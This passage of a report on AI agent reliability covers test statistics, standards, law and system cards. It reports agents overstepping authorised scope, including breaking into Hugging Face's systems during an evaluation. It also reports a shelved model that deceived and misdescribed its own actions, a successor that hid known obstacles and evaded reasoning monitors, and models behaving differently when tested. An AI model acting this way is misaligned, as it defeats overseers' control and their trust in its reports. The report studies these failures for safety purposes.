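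The success rate needed to break even rises with the cost of a failure:

| Cost of an undetected failure | Agent acts alone | Reviewer catches 90% of failures | Reviewer catches every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 20% |
| $500 | 98.0% | 86.7% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 99.99% | 99.92% | 20% |

If a reviewer catches every failure, the reliability a system needs depends only on the price of a check. Real reviewers miss some failures, and when each failure costs $100,000, a reviewer who misses one in ten barely lowers the required reliability. Having a human approve everything is therefore a weak safeguard for high-stakes work unless someone has measured how many failures the human catches.

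Review can also cost more than it saves. If each failure costs $500, this is true of even a perfect check once the agent succeeds on more than 99.6% of tasks. At that success rate, the reviewer sees only one failure in 250 tasks and may have stopped looking closely.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) estimates that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need "three to five nines", meaning success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and says no current agent comes close. The range is five researchers' judgement rather than a calculation, but the bottom row of the table shows that requirements this high arise easily when one failure does thousands of times as much harm as a success does good.

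### How many clean runs a claim needs

An agent that has never failed in testing may still fail at a rate too low for the test to detect. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test needs over 50% more runs to support the same claim.

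| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The Princeton study ran 191 tasks five times each under normal conditions, or 955 runs per agent. Even if an agent had never failed, those runs would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%, which isn't enough to establish 99.9% reliability. Repeated runs of the same task also aren't independent. If an agent always gets the same result on a given task, the study has only 191 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.6%.

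The bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a judge misses half of them, as the small human check of ShellBench suggested for safety failures, n runs with no recorded failures support only a weaker bound of 6/n.

Time is another obstacle. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to complete 300,000 runs, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. In 75 days, the agent could complete 75,000 runs, enough to show at best a failure rate below 1 in 25,000. Pan and colleagues propose that the operator retest whatever each update affects.

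Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets in engineering. Aviation allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore rely on the failure rates of parts and the independence of backups. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model. An operator can still put a simple, well-understood barrier around the agent, such as a payment limit, and base much of the safety claim on the barrier instead.

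### When a clean test doesn't carry over

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose an agent completes 300,000 test runs without failing, but 1% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, and the agent fails on 5% of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 in 2,000, fifty times the bound of 1 in 100,000 from the test. Running the same test more times would not reveal the problem.

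Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions where failures are likely or severe. Testers can run more task cycles, corrupt the inputs, or make the environment harsher with faulty tools and changed data formats. For agents, testers can also add trap content, corrupted memory and targets that the agent has no permission to touch. Such tests find failures that would take years to find by random sampling. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from these tests, testers also need to know how often the tested conditions occur.

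A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects an evaluation, its test results overstate how carefully it works for customers. Tests can also understate the safety of the deployed system, since developers sometimes switch off production safeguards to test the model alone.

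### Counting failures in use

Monitoring after release covers the requests that people actually make, but a count of failures means little without a record of how much the system did. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, in self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is usually much less serious than a crash.

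| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its counts varied about twice as much from month to month as a standard model of random events (a Poisson model) assumes. After allowing for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero, but they could still detect improvement at Cruise and Pony AI. They conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

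Public collections of AI incidents don't record how much the agents were used, in task-hours or tool calls, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to estimate incident rates. Incident reports can still reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The Princeton submission proposes an AI counterpart to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, where aviation staff report problems confidentially. Each AI report would be labelled as a failure of consistency, predictability or another dimension.

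Developers are best placed to supply rates. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of the model that involves tools. A company that does this can count the flagged actions and the total tool calls. People would still need to check the flags, since a monitor will raise some false alarms and miss some real cases.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

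A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability. No heading in those chapters mentions consistency across repeated runs, calibration or the severity of failures, although the text under the headings could include figures on them.

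"Robustness" means something different in the card than in the Princeton study. The chapter covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, and prompt injection. The Princeton tests leave out such attacks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same division. A customer who looked for robustness in these documents could easily mistake resistance to attackers for tolerance of ordinary variation.

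The cards cover conduct in much more detail, with sections on whether a model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids deceiving its users. These sections partly overlap with compliance in the Princeton scheme. OpenAI's safety overview also comes close to measuring severity. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. This ratio helps a company choose between the two models, but the company can't use it to calculate costs without knowing the underlying rate.

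In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a test of whether models stay within their authorised scope. It built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. No violations in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%, and none in 3,000 with a rate as high as 0.1%.

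### Standards and law

The published frameworks mostly prescribe a process and let the developer or user decide how reliable a system must be. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide from 2023, organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. TEVV-Athlon, a 2026 NIST draft, adds a method for evaluations in which evaluators state the objective, build a test for the context, apply the measurements and then question the evidence. Pan and colleagues find both useful but insist that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use.

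ISO, the international standards body, has taken a similar approach. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an organisation can be certified under it without showing any particular failure rate. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, is more relevant to agents because it covers cases where every component works as designed but the system is still unsafe, as happens in many agent failures.

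Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The article sets no numerical thresholds and prescribes no measure of consistency, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

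An amending law postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that changes airline bookings would probably fall outside both groups.

Ordinary liability law already applies to errors made by AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A company can't escape such a claim by showing that the chatbot was accurate on average.

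In March 2026, the Princeton researchers answered questions about agent security from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They argued that unreliable behaviour is a security threat even when nobody attacks the agent. Inconsistency also helps attackers. If an agent wrongly approves an unauthorised request 10% of the time, someone who can ask 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval.

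They want organisations to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a test environment, with higher minimums for financial transactions than for internal research, and to repeat the tests at regular intervals. They ask NIST to standardise repeated-run tests, check the quality of benchmarks and set reliability requirements by sector, much as Safety Integrity Levels set them by the consequences of failure. The submission relied on the study's preprint, whose consistency formula was wrong. The requests don't depend on the consistency scores, but the mistake is a good reason to settle the formulas before they become part of any requirement.

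### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better at completing complex tasks, but OpenAI held it back because of its conduct. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling the user about its work.

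Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the problem. The model had become less "lazy", or less likely to stop before finishing a task. But an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed its limits, and this one sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said the right balance is still hard to find.

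Both faults affect how much checking a user has to do. A reviewer who can trust an agent's account of its work can read it and inspect only the doubtful parts. If the account may be false, the reviewer has to inspect everything, and the effort of checking approaches that of doing the task. The case also shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on OpenAI's scope test at its launch on 3 September, and within a month its intended successor had failed to meet the company's standard for scope.

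OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". According to the summary that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

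OpenAI therefore released a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, in one of the two areas that had led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than the shelved version, because the comparison is only with GPT-6 Astra. Jain described the required standard in words and gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it.

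### Undoing errors and stepping in

Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the Princeton four, recoverability and governability, which apply to systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is how well people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure, the average time to recover and the share of undo attempts that succeed. Governability is how well people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time, for instance by tracing where a stored fact came from and deleting it.

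Recoverability lowers the success rate an agent needs. In the cost example, an agent that acts alone must succeed 98.0% of the time to break even when each failure costs $500. If its operator can undo 95% of failures for $10 each, the average cost of a failure drops to 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $500 = $34.50, and the agent breaks even at 78%. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, so its scores on the four Princeton dimensions need not change. However, the operator can undo a failure only if someone notices it in time, and some failures, such as sending a confidential email, can't be undone.

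Governability depends on controls that the agent can't switch off. Pan and colleagues want every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message to pass through an independent gate that compares it with what the user authorised. They suggest specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while trusting it no more than unknown software. When one agent delegates to another, the gate should check the original authorisation, because a summary passed between agents can leave out its limits.

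These are properties of the software and people around a model, so it makes sense to leave them off a scorecard that compares models. Rabanser and colleagues left out availability and maintainability for a similar reason. But a company deciding whether to switch on an agent is judging the whole system. A more serious concern is that, as Pan and colleagues concede, nobody has yet quantified how much such controls improve reliability in the field. Monitoring may also get harder, since OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

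### Why a score is not a certificate

On its tracker, Princeton University recommends that organisations require "reliability certification" before they deploy an agent. But Rabanser and colleagues warn in the study that developers can game the metrics, and that good scores could be used to justify premature deployment. The two positions are compatible if an agent must reach a minimum score and then pass further scrutiny before it is deployed.

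An unreliable system can pass a reliability threshold by chance if its developer makes enough attempts, even without any dishonesty. Suppose a certificate requires 100 runs with no serious failure, and a developer's agent has a true failure rate of 1%. The agent will pass 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer submits five versions with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. To guard against this, a certifier would have to know about the failed attempts or test the chosen version again on new tasks.

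Reading the model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable either. Pan and colleagues point out that a model can write a fluent explanation after reaching its conclusion some other way, and that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument. Checking each step against a source or a tool's output can catch specific errors, but it can't show that the written steps produced the answer.

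Pan and colleagues propose replacing a single score with a reliability case, a written argument that states the system's intended function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the measurements and their limits, and the changes that would require new tests. They advise writing it before giving a system more autonomy, starting with tasks where a person confirms each result, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.
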